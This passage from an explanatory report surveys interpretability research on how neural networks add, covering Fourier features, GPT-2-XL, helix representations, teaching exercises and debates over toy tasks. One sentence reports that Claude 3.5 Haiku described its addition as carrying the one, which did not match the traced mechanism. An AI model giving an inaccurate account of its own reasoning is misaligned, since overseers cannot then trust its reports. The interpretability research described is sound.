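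They trained on 90% of the pairs and kept each pair together with its mirror image, so a model that had not seen $a+b$ had not seen $b+a$ either. The random split that Nanda and colleagues used allowed a model to be tested on $a+b$ after training on $b+a$. When each letter always had the same picture, the single-layer model memorised the training pairs and generalised only much later.

Its attention used frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. The attention weights and the vectors that attention carried each contained waves in a single input, but the input to the neurons consisted mostly of products such as $\cos(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$. So attention did the multiplying in this model, whereas the neurons do much of it in the mainline model.

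The fourth step of the procedure needed a substitute, because the model outputs pixels and has no matrix that maps neurons to 23 logits. Kim and colleagues started the result position with the correct picture, recorded the model's activity, and used it to estimate the directions that represent each answer. The neurons' inputs, projected onto these directions, matched the trigonometric identities for $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. This is a looser test than reading a weight matrix, because the directions come from the model's activity, not its weights.

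With 256 different pictures for each letter, the model had to recognise handwriting as well as add. Kim and colleagues found that it first determined the sum, while the noise was still heavy, and then refined the image. To find when this change happened, they took a wrong answer, added noise at different stages, and checked whether the model could still correct it. They could predict when the model would lose this ability from how widely its activity was spread across frequencies ($R^2 = 0.84$). This measure works while the model draws a single image, so it doesn't require copies of the model saved during training.

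### Arithmetic in language models

In ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, the answer can keep growing. Waves repeat, so a network using waves alone can't distinguish 108 from a number a full period away. It also needs some record of size. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that a language model combines waves with a record of size.

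They took GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260. It reached 99.74% accuracy on sums held out of training. They then converted the output of each layer into scores for possible answers. For "Put together 15 and 93", where the answer is 108, the top-scoring answers between layers 20 and 30 were often within 10 of the right number but rarely exact. The MLP in layer 33 gave higher scores to even numbers, and the one in layer 45 gave higher scores to numbers with the right last digit.

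The scores had a few short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with much longer waves. A wave with a period of 520 scores both 107 and 108 within 0.0001 of its peak, but it gives low scores to numbers far away. A wave with a period of 2 separates 107 from 108 completely but gives 108 and 8 the same score. In the example, five waves together were enough to single out 108.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with filters that removed either the long waves or the short ones. Removing the long waves from the attention layers or the short waves from the MLPs did not hurt performance. They conclude that the MLPs mostly estimate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mostly compute its remainders.

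Training on text affected how the model learned to add. The same architecture, trained on the sums from random starting weights, developed only the long waves and was less accurate. It reached perfect test accuracy when Zhou and colleagues gave it the embeddings of a model trained on text. The periods 2, 5 and 10 suit decimal notation, and the embeddings of many other pretrained models contain them too. So a small network trained from scratch on sums would have been a poor guide to how GPT-2-XL adds.

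Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make a stronger claim about three mid-sized models. They find that the models represent a number as a generalised helix, a spiral that combines a straight line for its size with circles for its remainders, and conclude that the models add by using the Clock on this helix. A model could in principle add along the line alone, but preliminary results for one of the three, GPT-J, suggest that this would be much less accurate because its straight-line representation is noisy. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the circles correct such errors, much as people add with digits rather than a slide rule.

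Other researchers doubt that there is a single algorithm. According to *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), some researchers report algorithmic parts, including attention heads that pass on carries, while others hold that correct answers come from a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour some answers over others.

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.), seems to support parts of both views. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the size of the sum, while another, which behaves like a small lookup table, determined from the final digits 6 and 9 that the answer ends in 5. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying the one, which did not match the pathways the researchers had traced.

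A lookup table for final digits can partly be described as a set of waves, because any function of a number's last digit is a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, plus a constant. Four of those five periods stand out in GPT-2-XL. The Anthropic study therefore matches Zhou and colleagues' finding that the model estimates the answer's size and last digit separately, but it doesn't show that the model multiplies sines and cosines.

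There is therefore strong evidence that language models trained on text represent numbers partly as waves, and fairly strong evidence that they combine a rough size with exact remainders. The evidence that they add by the mainline model's method is weaker, because even in a one-layer transformer, a good fit to waves couldn't distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm.

### Use in teaching

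ARENA includes the modular-addition analysis as an optional exercise. Balcells worked through it with Régis Schiavi after a group at the Recurse Center, a programming retreat in New York, had finished most of the course. He found it harder than the other material. The exercise is valuable partly because students can check each stage against a known result.

The network also became a starting point for research projects. Nanda's forum post listed open problems, and he later wrote a longer list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), which included problems on small algorithmic tasks and on studying training. He mentored Chughtai's work on groups in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Wu and colleagues did part of their work in the same programme, and their result corrected Nanda's paper. Stander and colleagues thank Nanda for telling them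 not to "hold back for fear of offending" him.

Exercises like this teach students to expect that a network contains a neat algorithm and that known mathematics will reveal it. Students who learn only this may give up too early when the spectrum is dense, or accept the first algorithm that fits.

### Whether toy tasks mislead

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made the general case against such work in a series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023). He argued that researchers should show that interpretability works on problems engineers care about, and that toy tasks are too easy a test because a person could write the program by hand. Someone who already knows how to add with waves can look for waves in the model. Large models do many things that nobody knows how to program, so the hard part of studying them is thinking of the right hypothesis. Wu and colleagues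 cite one of his posts for a related complaint, that many papers rely on human intuition to judge the quality of an interpretation.

Casper also released two small networks, an image classifier and a transformer, that he had trained on labels from rules he kept secret. He challenged mechanistic interpretability researchers to recover the rules from the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn posted solutions to both within a few months, showing that the techniques can reveal a rule the researcher doesn't know in advance. But the networks were small, and Casper had picked rules that a person could state in a line or two, so the solutions don't answer his point about scale.

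The dispute over permutations both supports and weakens Casper's case. Stander and colleagues had every possible input, a small network and well-developed mathematics, yet reached a different conclusion from Chughtai and colleagues about the same kind of network. They warned that people should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. If interpretation is this uncertain for 120 permutations, confidence about a language model needs far more support than it usually gets. But researchers could discover the error only because the setting was small. Wu and colleagues could compare each guarantee with the network's exact accuracy, which nobody can do for a language model.

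A second defence of studying small networks is that they share features with large ones. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that if this universality fails, the field should put its effort into automated tools that work directly on large models. Their results support only the weak version of universality. GPT-2-XL also gives only partial support, since it uses the same kind of waves as the modular addition network but its parts divide the work differently.

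In his review of the forum post, Nanda saw little left to learn from small algorithmic tasks. He has since moved further from complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his team at Google DeepMind say they now choose problems for their direct use to AI safety and measure progress on stand-ins for those problems, called proxy tasks. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends the goal of complete understanding.

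The field has not settled on either pragmatic or ambitious interpretability. Barez and colleagues list them as two of six research orientations, with different goals and assumptions. One way to keep the ambitious goal within reach is to use training methods, which they describe, that push most of a model's weights to zero and make its circuits easier to read. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability, and cite recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims.
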